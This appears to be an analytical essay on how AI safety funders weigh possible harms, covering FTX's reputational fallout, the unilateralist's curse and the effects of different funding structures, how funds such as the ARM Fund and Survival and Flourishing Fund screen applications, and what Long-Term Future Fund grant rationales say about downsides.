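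Between November 2022 and February 2023, interviewers on American campuses asked 233 students who had heard of effective altruism what the term meant and where they had first heard it. Only 13 mentioned FTX or Bankman-Fried. But someone who had learned about the movement in 2021 and come to distrust it in 2022 could answer both questions without mentioning FTX. A commenter suggested asking people directly about their concerns. In a separate poll, organisers of university groups rated their worry about how their campus saw them at 3.8 out of 10. Only two mentioned FTX, and both said they had seen no effect.

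The damage was much clearer inside the movement. Rethink Priorities surveyed effective altruists in December 2022. Of the 951 people who rated their satisfaction with the community before and after the collapse, 43% gave a lower rating afterwards, 53% the same rating and 4% a higher one. The average rating fell by about 0.6 points on a ten-point scale. More than 30% of respondents had substantially lost trust in the movement's leaders or public figures, although most still trusted its organisations. Respondents were more likely to agree (47%) than disagree (21%) that the community had responded well to the crisis.

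The effect on satisfaction had not started to fade after one year, though one reader had expected it to be negligible within two. *Updates on Community Health Survey Results* (Moss, Jamie E and Sleegers, 2024) reports average satisfaction of 6.77 around the end of 2023, down from 6.99 shortly after the collapse. Other controversies may have contributed to the further drop.

None of these surveys covers the people whose opinions matter most to a group working on AI policy. A random sample of 5,600 adults will probably include no more than one or two people who help write AI laws. *How has FTX's collapse affected public perception of EA?* mentions reports that people in policy were unusually alarmed by FTX. It calls these reports plausible, but one author guesses that effective altruists in policy overestimate how much outsiders care. Researchers could test this guess by giving legislative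 staff the same policy memo with different funders named on the cover.

### Misconduct and association

Bankman-Fried's fraud is proven, but the law firm Mintz found no evidence that any employee, project leader or trustee at Effective Ventures had known about it. Mintz interviewed dozens of people and reviewed tens of thousands of messages and documents. Britain's charity regulator also investigated Effective Ventures, as BeInCrypto's *FTX Fallout Continues* notes, but an investigation does not by itself show that anyone did wrong.

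Effective Ventures published no further details of the Mintz investigation, citing confidentiality and legal privilege. It acknowledged that knowledge of a crime was not the only concern. Even if leaders did not know about the fraud, they could have overlooked warning signs about a donor they praised in public. Critics can fairly question the leaders' judgement on this, but it would be unfair to apply the same criticism to a researcher who received a $30,000 grant and had never met Bankman-Fried.

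FTX's estate sued Lightcone to get its money back, which it could demand even from a charity that had done nothing wrong. But someone who reads only that the estate sued an AI safety group may think Lightcone was an accomplice.

People sometimes keep their distance from a group even when nobody has accused it of anything. In October 2025, three political writers published *Deciding to Win*, a report on how the Democratic Party could win more elections. They had hired Lightcone Infrastructure to build the report's website in a week. When Lightcone described the job in its appeal for donations, the report's team asked it to add a disclaimer that they had chosen Lightcone solely because it could build an excellent website quickly, and that they did not endorse its other activities or its philosophy. This may have been ordinary political caution, and the disclaimer probably did Lightcone no harm.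 A group that relies on politicians to appear at its events would be harmed more if they all distanced themselves in this way.

### When a grantee embarrasses its funder

Reputational damage can also spread from a grantee to its funder. In 2024 Good Ventures, the foundation Tuna and Moskovitz use to fund Open Philanthropy's grants, stopped funding several areas, including almost all work to build the rationality community, the circle of readers and writers around LessWrong. Open Philanthropy could no longer recommend that Good Ventures fund Lightcone.

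Habryka says Open Philanthropy was avoiding anything that might do unacceptable damage to Moskovitz's reputation. In 2025, Lightcone attributed the loss of several funders to "political or institutional constraints" rather than doubts about its work. This is the view of a group that lost its funding, and Good Ventures may have had other reasons.

Eli Rose, who used to evaluate Lightcone for Open Philanthropy, partly supports Habryka's account. Because Good Ventures withdrew, Open Philanthropy never decided whether to continue funding Lightcone, and Rose doesn't know what it would have decided. But Rose thinks LessWrong has had a strongly positive effect on bringing people and knowledge into AI safety. The withdrawal therefore does not show that the grantmakers changed their minds about Lightcone's direct effect.

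The withdrawal and the end of the Future Fund cut Lightcone's budget from about $8 million a year to $3 million. Habryka estimated in 2024 that funders who had provided two-thirds of its money in 2022 were gone, and that the FTX settlement would absorb another sixth. Individual donors replaced part of the lost funding. Vitalik Buterin and Jed McCaleb, who both made fortunes in cryptocurrency, gave $1 million each in 2023, and by 2025 donations covered Lightcone's costs. But it expected to close if it could not raise at least $1.4 million for 2026.

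In 2023, a manager of the Long-Term Future Fund wrote that the fund could not make a small number of grants its managers liked, for legal or public-relations reasons. For the most promising of these, a manager tried to connect the applicant with another funder.

### Estimating the loss to other projects

An evaluator could estimate the harm that a grant might do to other projects as

expected loss = p × n × L,

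where p is the chance that the grant leads to a scandal, n the number of other projects exposed to it, and L the average loss per project. Suppose a funder is considering a $1 million grant, and each exposed project raises $1 million a year.

| Chance of a scandal | Projects exposed | Loss per project | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50 | $100,000 | $50,000 |
| 1% | 50 | $500,000 | $250,000 |
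| 10% | 5 | $100,000 | $50,000 |
| 10% | 50 | $100,000 | $500,000 |

In the first and third rows, the expected loss is 5% of the grant, which would rarely change a decision. In the last row, it is 50%, so the funder should probably decline unless the project is unusually good or can reduce the risk. Separating projects legally, as Effective Ventures is doing, lowers n, and checking donors and managers more carefully lowers p.

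The FTX scandal provides some evidence about L. Many charities that raise money for a particular cause lost almost nothing, while EA Funds' giving was 40% to 50% below normal in one important month. A loss of that size for a whole year would correspond to the $500,000 in the second row.

Lightcone's case provides very little evidence about p. One of its three largest funders turned out to be financed by fraud, but this doesn't imply that a third of large donors are. A scandal at a grantee also differs from a scandal at a donor, and is probably smaller. Funders could improve the estimate by reviewing ten years of grants and counting how many led to a scandal that made another project lose a donor, partner or recruit.

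Multiplying the averages may also understate the harm. A project that loses a donor can look for another, but if fifty lose donors in the same month, they all appeal to the same few people, as happened after FTX.

Almost nobody makes this calculation, and some of the reasons are good. Serious scandals are rare, so any estimate of their probability is mostly a guess. Much of the loss falls on other organisations, and the funder may never hear about it. A funder that published a 5% chance of scandal beside a grantee's name could damage the grantee's reputation and invite a lawsuit. Funders could avoid this by keeping individual estimates private and publishing only totals for all their grants.

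The Long-Term Future Fund manager who described the blocked grants also admitted that the fund had not tracked its harmful grants well enough to name the ten worst, though it was working on this.

### When caution becomes bias

A loss counts even if the people who caused it were being unfair. If a senator's staff stop taking calls from ten honest policy groups because their funder also supports an unpopular forum, the groups still lose influence. Good Ventures could be right to stop funding Lightcone even if every criticism of Lightcone was wrong. If association with Lightcone had reduced the value of Coefficient Giving's $351 million of grants in 2025 by 1%, the loss would have been about $3.5 million, more than Lightcone's annual budget.

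This argument can justify dropping almost any small grantee, because nobody has measured the 1% and a nervous funder can always imagine it. A researcher who publicly criticises a powerful AI company, or argues for a ban on its products, will embarrass somebody, and may be doing what the field needs. If the expected benefit of a grant is $1 million and the expected damage to other projects is $200,000, the funder should make the grant, but a rule against funding anything that could end up in a hostile newspaper article would block it.

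Funders can also increase the damage by withdrawing in response to a scandal. If they leave whenever someone attacks a group's associations, opponents have more reason to make such attacks. The risk is greater in AI safety because the field has so few large funders, and losing two of them can close an organisation that the grantmakers themselves consider valuable.

Funders can test an objection to a grantee by asking whether people would still object if they knew all the facts. They would still object to a director who hid a conflict of interest or a charity that ignored warnings about a donor, but mostly not to a group that once rented a room to somebody notorious. A funder that declines a grant because of an objection that fails this test could record how highly it rated the project before considering publicity, and then pass the application to a funder with less to lose, as the Long-Term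 Future Fund's managers tried to do. If those records showed that critics of AI companies were turned down more often than equally rated projects that offended nobody, the funder would have evidence of bias.

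## How funders try to screen out harmful projects

A funder that rejects a project cannot stop others from funding it. This is good if the funder was only worried about publicity. But if it expected the project to do harm, rejecting it achieves nothing once a less careful or less well-informed funder supports the project. Whether harmful projects get money therefore depends on how funders behave as a group, as well as on how well each one checks its own applicants.

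### The unilateralist's curse

Suppose several funders all want to do good, and any of them could pay for a project alone. Each estimates the project's value with some error. The project goes ahead if the most optimistic funder likes it, even if all the others think it harmful. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) calls this the unilateralist's curse. It resembles the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has probably overestimated the prize. It can happen even when nobody is selfish or biased. For example, many people could have released wild rabbits in Australia, and the rabbits became a pest after one landowner released a couple of dozen in 1859, expecting no trouble.

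Let V be the project's true value, and suppose that a funder backs the project when V plus a random error is above zero. If F(x) is the chance that an error is smaller than x, the chance that at least one of N funders backs the project is

1 − F(−V)^N.

If a harmful project has a value of −1, and funders' errors in estimating that value are independent and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, a single funder backs it 16% of the time. The chance that at least one funder backs it is 58% with five funders and 82% with ten.

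To bring the chance that at least one of five funders backs a harmful project back down to 16%, each funder may back it only about 3.4% of the time. That means refusing anything with an estimated value below about +0.8. This higher bar rarely stops a good project from being funded. If a project is worth +1, a single funder backs it 84% of the time, but at least one of five funders with the higher bar backs it 99% of the time. The group does better because five estimates contain more information than one, as long as the funders adjust their bar for the size of the group.

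| How the decision is made | A project worth −1 gets money | A project worth +1 gets money |
|---|---|---|
| One funder decides | 16% | 84% |
| Any of five can fund it | 58% | Almost 100% |
| Any of five can fund it, with a bar of about +0.8 | 16% | 99% |
| Three of five must agree | 3% | 97% |
| Five average their estimates | 1% | 99% |
| Any of five can veto it | Almost 0% | 42% |

The last row shows the unilateralist's curse in reverse. Bostrom and colleagues point out that when anyone can block a project, the most pessimistic person decides, so too many good projects are blocked.

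They also calculate the bar that would do the most good across projects of every quality, assuming true values follow a bell curve centered on zero. It is 0.54 for two funders and 1 for four. The +0.8 bar for five funders is lower because it is only meant to keep them from backing one particular bad project more often than a single funder would.

Funders could in principle guard against harmful projects without talking to each other. A funder who pays for a project that others would have funded anyway changes nothing, so its decision matters only if everyone else has said no, which is a reason to doubt its own favourable view. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* applies this reasoning to an example in which 15 people each have an impression that is right 75% of the time. Those with a favourable impression should go ahead only about 15% of the time. If they all acted on their impressions,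 somebody would go ahead with a harmful project 99% of the time. The 15% rule reduces this to 43%, but the group also misses 18% of good projects. Asking each other would work much better, since a majority vote would be wrong only 2% of the time.

### Shared errors and useful dissent

Real funders read the same forums and ask the same experts for references, so their errors are not independent. If all five made exactly the same error, they would behave like one funder, and the harmful project would get money 16% of the time instead of 58%. If half of the variance in their errors is shared, the figure is about 41%.

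Shared errors therefore weaken the curse, but they also make agreement less informative. Averaging five estimates leaves a 1% chance of backing the harmful project if the errors are independent, but about a 10% chance if half of the variance is shared. Shared errors also make it more likely that every funder refuses a good project. Five funders would all refuse a project worth +1 about 0.01% of the time if their errors were independent, but 16% of the time if they shared every error.

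A commenter on *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* imagines a population in which 90% take their opinion from one guru. Anyone who disagrees with the guru looks like a lone maverick, even if the other 10% reached the same conclusion from many starting points. In AI safety funding, this could happen if most funders deferred to a few well-known grantmakers. The commenter suggests that people should form their opinions separately and then act on the opinions of the group.

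The essay argues that the world already has plenty of pressure to conform, and that another rule against acting alone would mostly slow progress. Bostrom and colleagues concede that much of what people now regard as progress began with dissidents whom their contemporaries tried to stop. They reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that the curse may have done good in the past only because it offset excessive respect for authority.

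The managers of the Long-Term Future Fund were the first to pay for Robert Miles's videos explaining AI safety, when other funders doubted that this kind of public communication was worthwhile. They now consider it one of their better grants. A rule requiring most funders to agree would probably have delayed it, although the grant would have done little harm if the managers had been wrong.

The model also assumes that funders disagree only because some of them are mistaken, but they can also disagree about what counts as harm. If one funder pays for a campaign to halt AI development and another refuses because it wants the benefits of AI sooner, raising both funders' thresholds for approving grants doesn't make either decision more accurate.

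### How the AI Risk Mitigation Fund scores applications

The AI Risk Mitigation Fund (ARM Fund) launched in December 2023 as a spin-off of the Long-Term Future Fund. According to its *Our grantmaking process*, one manager, the principal investigator, studies each application's benefits, drawbacks and cost, writes an assessment and gives a score from −5 to +5. Other managers can then read the application and the assessment and add their own scores. The fund approves the grant if the average score is above a high threshold, probably between 2.5 and 3.

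This gives a worried manager a lot of influence but not a veto. If three managers give a project +5 and a fourth gives it −5, the average is 2.5, which just meets the lower threshold. If the first three give only +4, the average falls to 1.75 and the fund rejects the project. With six managers and one score of −5, the other five have to average at least +4 for the project to reach that threshold.

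The procedure has two weaknesses. The other managers read the principal investigator's assessment before they score, so a mistake in it can affect every score. They could reduce this risk by writing down a first score before reading it. The scale also stops at −5, so a manager who thinks a project would embarrass the field and one who thinks it would start a new race between AI companies may both give −5, though the second harm is far larger.

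The fund partly makes up for this by separately screening for projects that are too likely to do serious harm. It worries most about work that could significantly speed up AI progress or that lends itself to safety-washing. It also tries to avoid people who might commit academic fraud or make the field hostile to open inquiry. This screen covers three of the side effects discussed in earlier sections, but the fund doesn't estimate their size in any common unit, and it leaves each manager to judge how much risk is too much.

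After the managers approve a grant, other reviewers check it for issues outside the managers' expertise, mainly charity law. Almost every approved grant passes, so this check probably stops few harmful projects.

ARM Fund's *Introducing the AI Risk Mitigation Fund* (2023) describes an advisory board that includes senior people from Open Philanthropy and the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. These advisers can warn the fund about applicants it doesn't know, but they may also pass on their employers' blind spots. It is hard to tell how well this has worked because the fund has announced no grants on its website, according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*. The fund did contribute about $2 million to the first round of Lightcone Commons.

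### Projects that other funders have turned down

A new donor who finds a promising but unfunded project should wonder why no one has funded it. Other funders may not have looked at it, or several may have turned it down because they know something the donor doesn't. Projects still seeking money tend to be those that better-informed funders have already refused, a problem called adverse selection.

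In 2023, a manager of the Long-Term Future Fund described some rejected applications, with details changed to protect the applicants. One was full of fashionable terms and came with endorsements from people in the community, but after reading it closely the managers could not see how the work differed from ordinary capabilities research. In another, an academic claimed to have a new line of research, but a respected scientist in a neighbouring field told the manager it was common. In a third, a different funder warned of serious doubts about the project leader's competence, in a field where mistakes could be dangerous.

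Some cases concerned integrity. When a colleague had heard rumours about an applicant, the manager investigated and found enough warning signs to recommend against the grant. The manager's examples of such signs were plagiarism, faked data, broken contracts and harm to colleagues. Other funders or private donors later paid for many of the rejected projects. Several donors said they had funded a project because they were sure the Long-Term Future Fund would do so more slowly, although in several of these cases the fund had already rejected it.

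Caution was also sometimes a mistake. The manager had minor worries about one applicant's history and began looking into them, but another funder paid for the project first, apparently without checking. The manager later followed up and was reasonably sure that none of the worries had come true. Waiting would have delayed a good project unnecessarily.

These cases show that some applicants are harmful or dishonest, but not how common such applicants are. The manager chose these examples partly because they illustrated possible harms, and reported that the fund rejected most projects simply because the expected results did not justify the cost.

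A refusal from a funder with plenty of money is a stronger warning to a new donor than a refusal from one short of money, provided that both refuse for similar reasons, because the richer funder turns down fewer harmless projects. Suppose 10% of projects are harmful, and an established funder refuses 90% of those. If it is short of money and also refuses 60% of harmless projects, 14% of the projects it refuses are harmful. If it has plenty of money and refuses only 20% of harmless projects, the figure is 33%.

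Funders often don't screen out harmful projects. When Good Ventures stopped funding whole areas, for example, it turned projects away regardless of their individual merits. *SFF is very suboptimal*, a 2026 account by one of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's evaluators, explains that Good Ventures is often happy for more flexible donors to concentrate on projects it won't fund. These donors probably find some of the best neglected projects, but they also have the most reason to ask why a project is neglected.

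### When weak screening pays

Someone at Manifund replied to the manager's cases by comparing funders to investors in start-ups. These investors can lose their money on 99 companies and still profit if the hundredth becomes enormous, so missing that company is a worse mistake than funding a bad one.

| Very good projects | Harmful projects | Projects worth about 0 | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
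| 1 at +1,000 | 4 at −100 | 95 | +600 |
| 2 at +1,000 | 3 at −1,000 | 95 | −1,000 |

In the first set, a funder who pays for everything does well. Screening improves on this only if it rarely blocks the one great project. A screen that blocks three-quarters of the harm prevents 300 in harm on average, so it is worth using only if it has less than a 30% chance of blocking the great project. In the second set, the same screen prevents 2,250 in harm, which is more than both great projects are worth together. It would be better than funding everything even if it blocked them both, though in that case funding nothing would be better still.

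Whether to fund every applicant depends on how harmful the worst projects are. If the four harmful projects in the first set were worth −250 each, together they would cancel out the great one. A funder who is unsure which set its applicants resemble should not fund them all if it thinks there is more than a 37.5% chance that they resemble the second set.

The person from Manifund guessed that the best projects are much better than the worst are bad, and that the best often look unpromising at first. Their prediction market company, Manifold, had looked dubious when it applied for its first grants, and two funders turned it down. But another commenter replied that an investor can lose no more than the money invested, while a grant can harm people who had no part in it. For example, a funder might support someone who puts politicians off AI safety for years or publishes dangerous information.

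The first set seems closer to the truth for most field-building. A reading group or online course could plausibly waste its participants' time, or send one or two of them into capabilities work, but it is unlikely to do a thousand times as much harm as a typical project does good. An event that introduces AI founders to investors, as a Singularity Institute event did for DeepMind's founders, could do much more harm. Funders should therefore screen most strictly where the worst plausible outcome is very bad, even if the grant is small, and spend less time on cheap projects that could do little harm.

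### What funders should tell each other

Sharing information is the most direct remedy for both the unilateralist's curse and adverse selection. By 2023, the Long-Term Future Fund and one team at Open Philanthropy had been sharing information semi-systematically for about a year. Data protection rules and the sensitivity of the information made sharing difficult for most applications.

Checking with other funders also takes time. Manifund had checked with the Long-Term Future Fund or another funder, Lightspeed Grants, on only about 2 of its 20 or so grants, mostly because it didn't want to bother them too much. Someone familiar with these checks thought they were worthwhile for grants above $50,000, and easier for funders that decide in rounds, because one funder can send another a list of forty names at once. A funder that decides continuously has to interrupt somebody for every name and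 wait for the slowest reply.

A critic of private sharing went through the manager's rejected applications and thought that funders should expose plagiarism and faked data publicly, and make subjective judgements about research quality independently. That left very few cases for private conversations. Another commenter was uncomfortable with funders telling each other anything they would not also tell the applicant. The manager agreed that funders should be more reluctant to share doubts about competence than doubts about character, but still thought some information had to stay private. The fund rarely gave applicants detailed reasons, partly because it had too few staff.

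An invented example shows why the critics are right to worry. Suppose 20 of 1,000 applicants have done something seriously wrong, and funders hear rumours about 15 of them. Suppose funders also hear false or exaggerated rumours about 5% of the 980 honest applicants, or about 49 people. If they refused everyone they had heard a rumour about, they would turn away about three honest people for each dishonest one, and the honest people wouldn't know what they had been accused of.

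Secrecy also gives more power to whoever speaks first. If a large funder tells all the others that an applicant is careless, the applicant may never get another chance, even if the funder has misunderstood. A researcher who wants to criticise that funder will also hesitate. Concentrated funding makes this worse, since Coefficient Giving expects to give about half of the money the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* lists for 2026.

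Funders can reduce these problems by sharing facts that others can check instead of verdicts. If an applicant took money for a study and never delivered it, that is useful for another funder to know, and the applicant can explain what happened. Passing on somebody's bad feeling from an interview is much less useful and less fair. Each funder should also record its own view before it hears from the others, and then tell the applicant about any serious accusation unless this would endanger someone. These steps would take more staff time than a private message, but they would preserve more of the independence that makes several funders better than one.

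### New arrangements since 2025

The Survival and Flourishing Fund lets its evaluators read each other's notes and discuss their opinions before they finalise their curves. One enthusiastic evaluator may still be enough to get a project funded. Some people prefer this because a grant then looks less like an endorsement by the whole fund, but it also allows the unilateralist's curse.

The evaluators may not know enough to correct each other either. *SFF is very suboptimal* says they lack the information that professional grantmakers have about many organisations, can't really coordinate with other funders, and may not be equipped to deal with adverse selection. Nobody is responsible for following an applicant from one year to the next. The 2026 round had about 200 proposals, up from about 120 in 2025, and the writer read none of them in full. The organisers replied that evaluators divide up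 the proposals and have to form an opinion on only 50.

The fund also makes fast grants through about 40 people called Speculators, who each control roughly $400,000 to $500,000 and can approve grants alone. If all 40 independently evaluated the project worth −1, at least one would almost certainly back it. Probably only a few look at each application, but a fast grant can still go out before slower checks are complete. In October 2026, the fund withdrew its recommendation of a grant to one researcher over public statements it found objectionable, but an earlier fast grant had already been paid out.

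Survival and Flourishing Corp, which organises the Survival and Flourishing Fund's rounds, can decline to arrange a grant, usually because it thinks the possible harm outweighs the benefit. In 2026, it began to ask outside organisations about disputed cases. According to the fund's *SFC Advisory Organizations Panel* (2026), nine organisations reviewed 30 to 35 proposed grants and answered positive, negative or abstain. The company does not have to follow their answers. It usually tells the fund's evaluators and Speculators how many were positive and negative, but shows individual answers only to its own staff and the funders.

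The panel gives advice on grants, but the company at first wrongly described it as able to approve or veto them. If each of nine organisations could block a project alone, a project worth +1 would survive only 21% of the time under the model's assumptions. The panel's advice is probably useful, because its members work in the same areas as the applicants and may know things that the evaluators don't. But this also means they may be judging competitors. For example, the Center for AI Safety, one of the four members that have agreed to be named, runs its own training programmes. The company expects to consult the panel more often if AI causes increasing disruption.

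Lightcone Commons uses a similar process but is open to many donors. *Lightcone Commons* explains that donors who want to fund the same project split the cost in proportion to how much each is giving away. A donor can still fund a project that nobody else supports, but has to pay for all of it. The platform also gives some people a budget for immediate grants, and repays them from the first money that the funded project receives in the next round. Somebody who backs a project that nobody else wants presumably isn't repaid, which gives them a reason to consider what others would decide without giving anyone a veto. *Introducing Lightcone Commons* adds that participants must be trusted to keep sensitive information confidential, so donors can learn things that nobody would publish.

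A public alternative is grantmaking.ai, a database of people and organisations seeking money for AI safety. *We're building grantmaking.ai* argues that experienced grantmakers share their opinions in private, where new donors can't see them. The site was therefore meant to publish applications, reviews and decisions, and to let applicants show where else they had applied. Its first round, in 2026, received 581 applications. Reviewers endorsed 91 and screened out 143, presumably not all for possible harm, and 33 projects shared $1 million. Applicants can see and answer public criticism, which removes much of the unfairness of a private warning. But few reviewers will publicly accuse someone of fraud unless they can prove it, so donors who rely on the site may miss the most serious doubts.

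The growing number of platforms also makes funders look more independent than they are. Dustin Moskovitz, Coefficient Giving's main donor, supplied $29 million of the $63 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in its main 2026 round, and pledged about $5 million for the first round of Lightcone Commons. Jaan Tallinn also gave to both. Each platform has different evaluators advising on the money, so applicants whose project is misjudged on one can still apply to another. But if either donor decided a certain kind of work was too risky, applicants doing that work could lose support on several platforms at once.

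## What published grant rationales say about possible harm

To learn whether a funder considered a possible harm, outsiders depend mostly on grant rationales, which are funders' published explanations of why they made a grant. Critics can check any harm mentioned in a rationale, but a funder who mentions none may still have considered the question privately.

### How much each funder publishes

The grant index on Open Philanthropy's old website lists each grant's title, recipient, focus area, amount and date. It shows, for example, that Epistea received $200,000 for an AI safety conference, but not what the grantmakers thought could go wrong. Open Philanthropy has sometimes explained a grant at length, as it did with OpenAI in 2017. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 announcement gives amounts without reasons.

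Manifund lists the largest grants made by people it has given a budget, including $100,000 in June 2025 to keep Apart Research's training programme going. Applicants on Manifund argue for their projects in public, but because they are asking for money, they have little reason to dwell on the harm those projects could do.

According to Longview Philanthropy's *Frontier AI Fund*, the fund supported 18 organisations in its first nine months, and their work included field-building. Longview offers its report on these grants to people considering giving more than $100,000. Those donors may get a frank account of the risks, but critics of the grants probably won't see it.

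The Long-Term Future Fund, which is now closing, was much more open. Its managers signed their explanations and often gave arguments against their own grants, so most of the public evidence about how funders think about harm comes from this fund.

### Twelve explanations compared

The table below classifies twelve of the Long-Term Future Fund's explanations for grants to teach, advise or bring together other people, rather than to give one person a stipend for study or research. Four come from the fund's *May 2021* payout report (2021), three from *July 2021* by Bergal, Habryka and colleagues (2021), four from the report by Bergal, Zhang and colleagues on January 2022 to April 2023, and one from the report by Zhang, Parikh and colleagues on the following eleven months.

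| Grant | Amount | What the manager wrote about possible harm | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Camp | $85,000 | Conflict at the camp, or a weak camp becoming the centre of the European field; the manager asked alumni about harm | Screened for |
| Online course on the economics of advanced AI | $71,500 | Misrepresenting ideas to gain a wider audience; the manager judged the teacher careful | Screened for |
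| Swiss summer research programme | $34,064 | The organisers had run earlier events without notable problems | Screened for |
| SPARC, a programme for gifted high school students | $15,000 | Nothing | Left out |
| Centre for the Governance of AI, as a new nonprofit | $177,000 | Nothing | Left out |
| Four extra students on a Swiss summer programme | $11,094 | Only that leaving some students unpaid could sour the group | Left out |
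| One-to-one support for aspiring researchers | $25,000 | Nothing | Left out |
| Event for winners of an alignment contest | $54,543 | Nothing | Left out |
| Workshop in Japan run by the AI company Conjecture | $72,827 | More influence for a company about which the manager had concerns | Estimated |
| MATS | $316,000 | Nothing | Left out |
| Meetups for readers of the blog Astral Codex Ten | $22,000 | Funders' goals could distort healthy local groups | Mentioned |
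| Websites for newcomers to AI safety | $99,330 | Poor websites could put newcomers off the field | Mentioned |

Six of the twelve published rationales don't mention harm, and only one quantifies it. None mentions that participants could go on to make AI more capable. This omission matters most for MATS, which received the largest of these grants and whose alumni have since supplied much of the public evidence on how many trainees go into capabilities work. The managers wrote more often about the character of the community, and rarely about the work that participants' former employers would lose.

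The managers chose which grants to write about at length, so these explanations are not a random sample. Bergal and colleagues explained only 15 of the 327 grants they reported paying out. They may have picked the most interesting ones, so harm could come up more or less often in the explanations than it did in their thinking about all the grants.

Published rationales also cover only the grants that funders made. If a manager turned a project down because it could do harm, the strongest evidence of that concern is in a rejection that nobody outside the fund saw. The Long-Term Future Fund's *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* supports this. Its writer, who led the fund, came to limit what they would consider based on how much legal and operational trouble it would cause the fund's host.

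### The one estimate

Conjecture wanted to bring about 40 people together in Japan for two days, half of them alignment researchers from Britain and America and half AI researchers and entrepreneurs from Japan. Caleb Parikh, who evaluated the grant, liked the plan but had doubts about Conjecture's leadership and so worried that the event would give the organization more influence.

Parikh also doubted that the grant would pay for anything new. An organisation with money it can spend freely has a reason to show funders its most appealing project, then spend the money this frees up on something they would like less. Because of these combined doubts, Parikh cut the grant's estimated cost-effectiveness to about a quarter of what it would otherwise have been, but warned that this discount was not particularly reliable.

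To be funded, a grant discounted this heavily has to look four times as good before the discount as the weakest grant a fund would make. Readers cannot tell how much of the discount was for harm and how much was for paying for something that would have happened anyway. But they can see that the worries mattered, and a reader who trusts Conjecture more can work out roughly how good the grant would look without those worries. Conjecture later told the fund that some of the Japanese participants were thinking of starting an alignment organisation, an indirect benefit that the discount did not include.

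### Following up a worry about AI Safety Camp

Habryka recommended a grant to AI Safety Camp in April 2019 but saw two ways it could do harm. Reviews of earlier camps suggested that conflict had spoiled the experience for many participants, and he thought a worse conflict was the most likely way for the grant to do serious damage. The camp could also become the main place to work on alignment in Europe, which had few others. If it was not good enough, the European field could suffer for a long time.

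When the fund next supported the camp, Habryka wrote that it was the grant he was "most uncertain about" in that round. Participants seemed to get too little guidance from experienced researchers, and no alignment researcher appeared to have commented on what they produced.

By 2021 the fund was the camp's most reliable supporter, so Habryka surveyed some past participants and talked to alumni who had since done promising work. None reported substantial harm. Some had benefited greatly, and at worst they thought the camp had been a slightly less valuable use of their time than the alternative. Habryka still worried about the lack of mentors, but concluded that the risk of harm was limited and that the camp was not crowding out similar programmes.

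Few funders have publicly tracked a reservation about one grantee across several grants like this. The check was better at finding harms that participants experienced directly, such as quarrels or a wasted month, than wider harms they might not notice, such as a weak camp lowering standards across Europe. Alumni who have done promising work are also the least likely to have been harmed. The Long-Term Future Fund did not report how many people Habryka asked.

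### Harms raised over other kinds of grant

The fund's managers did discuss capabilities externalities, but in connection with research grants. One example in the report by Zhang and colleagues is a $40,000 grant to turn research on steering language models, which means changing their behaviour by altering their internal activity while they run, into an academic paper. Better steering could make models more profitable and so speed up AI development, as RLHF may have done. Linchuan Zhang, the report's main writer, wrote that the managers often found it hard to decide whether to support useful alignment work with this drawback. Zhang guessed that they had made the right decision here, but didn't estimate the speed-up.

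In the same report, Zhang describes a $40,680 grant towards a master's degree in computer science at Stanford. The managers considered the risks to the student and thought a university would offer more social support than independent research. They did not raise the possibility that a graduate could use the degree to build more powerful AI. The managers seem to have considered whether the research they funded might advance AI capabilities, but not whether the people whose training they funded might do so, although one of them raised the second risk in 2023.

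In the rationale for a grant to a doctoral student, Adam Gleave, another manager, described a drawback of a growing field. Gleave would rather have ten researchers who each produce 1.1 units of research than eleven who each produce one. The total is the same, but each extra person adds communication overhead, and the average researcher's reputation affects who joins next.

Gleave put a much more precise price on the benefit than on the downside of growth. An extra $20,000 a year might buy two to eight more productive hours a week, which works out to about $50 to $200 an hour. For an hour of a typical junior safety researcher's time, Gleave would gladly pay $50, would lean towards paying $100, and would lean against paying $200. The comparison of ten researchers with eleven shows that Gleave thinks growth has a downside, but not whether that downside is equivalent to losing $1 an hour or $50.

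Evan Hubinger considered the loss of talent from other work when he evaluated a $100,000 grant to Aryeh Englander for the fund. Englander wanted to work half-time at Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory while studying for a PhD. Hubinger took into account the potentially useful work the laboratory would lose and called the grant "quite marginal". He put no figure on that loss, but explained that he supported the grant because Englander needed a PhD to lead safety projects at the laboratory.

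Reputation affected a grant to study how America regulates prediction markets. Zhang thought that a connection to effective altruism had been a mild advantage for this work in 2022 but a moderate liability in 2023, after FTX collapsed. The grantee and a collaborator disagreed and thought the connection still helped. Their disagreement shows that it is hard to estimate the size of a harm even when everyone involved has noticed it.

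### What Longview's private files contained

*Evaluation report — Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund* (Townsend, 2023), published by Giving What We Can, which advises donors, examined a fund that Longview runs for donors who want to reduce global catastrophic risks. In almost all cases where Giving What We Can could see the internal reasoning for a grant, Longview had considered downsides or a case against it, but Longview left this out of its public reports.

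Giving What We Can had written those reports with Longview's help, and accepted much of the blame. It recommended that future reports be more even-handed. The finding is good evidence that a funder can consider harm without publishing anything about it, so a blank in the table above does not show that a manager was careless.

The files did not always show a thorough search for problems. In one case, the reasoning about the people behind a project contained no negative points. Longview also made forecasts for some grants but generally checked them only when considering a renewal. Giving What We Can spent only about ten working days evaluating each organisation and saw just one grant that Longview had investigated thoroughly and then declined. It had also started the fund it was assessing.

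### Bergal's case that the good outweighs the harm

Bergal wrote several of the Long-Term Future Fund's explanations before moving full time to capacity-building at Coefficient Giving. In 2021, Bergal worried that the course on the economics of AI could misrepresent longtermist ideas to reach a wider audience, which would attract people who didn't understand the ideas and put off people who would have agreed with them. Bergal also gave a reason to think this unlikely, namely that the economist teaching the course presented ideas carefully.

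In 2026, the appendix to *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* raises the same harm again. In it, Bergal calls the harms of field-building "real and material" but probably outweighed. Bergal has heard several arguments that the overall effect was bad, or that whole classes of projects did disproportionate harm, but largely leaves them out because they are not the essay's main subject. Bergal invites readers who find these arguments decisive to discuss them in person.

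An essay encouraging people to take up field-building can reasonably leave some objections unanswered. But Bergal works for the field's largest funder, and no one else can check what is said in a private conversation. Even two pages on the strongest objection would have let critics see whether Bergal disagreed with them about the facts or about how much harm to accept.

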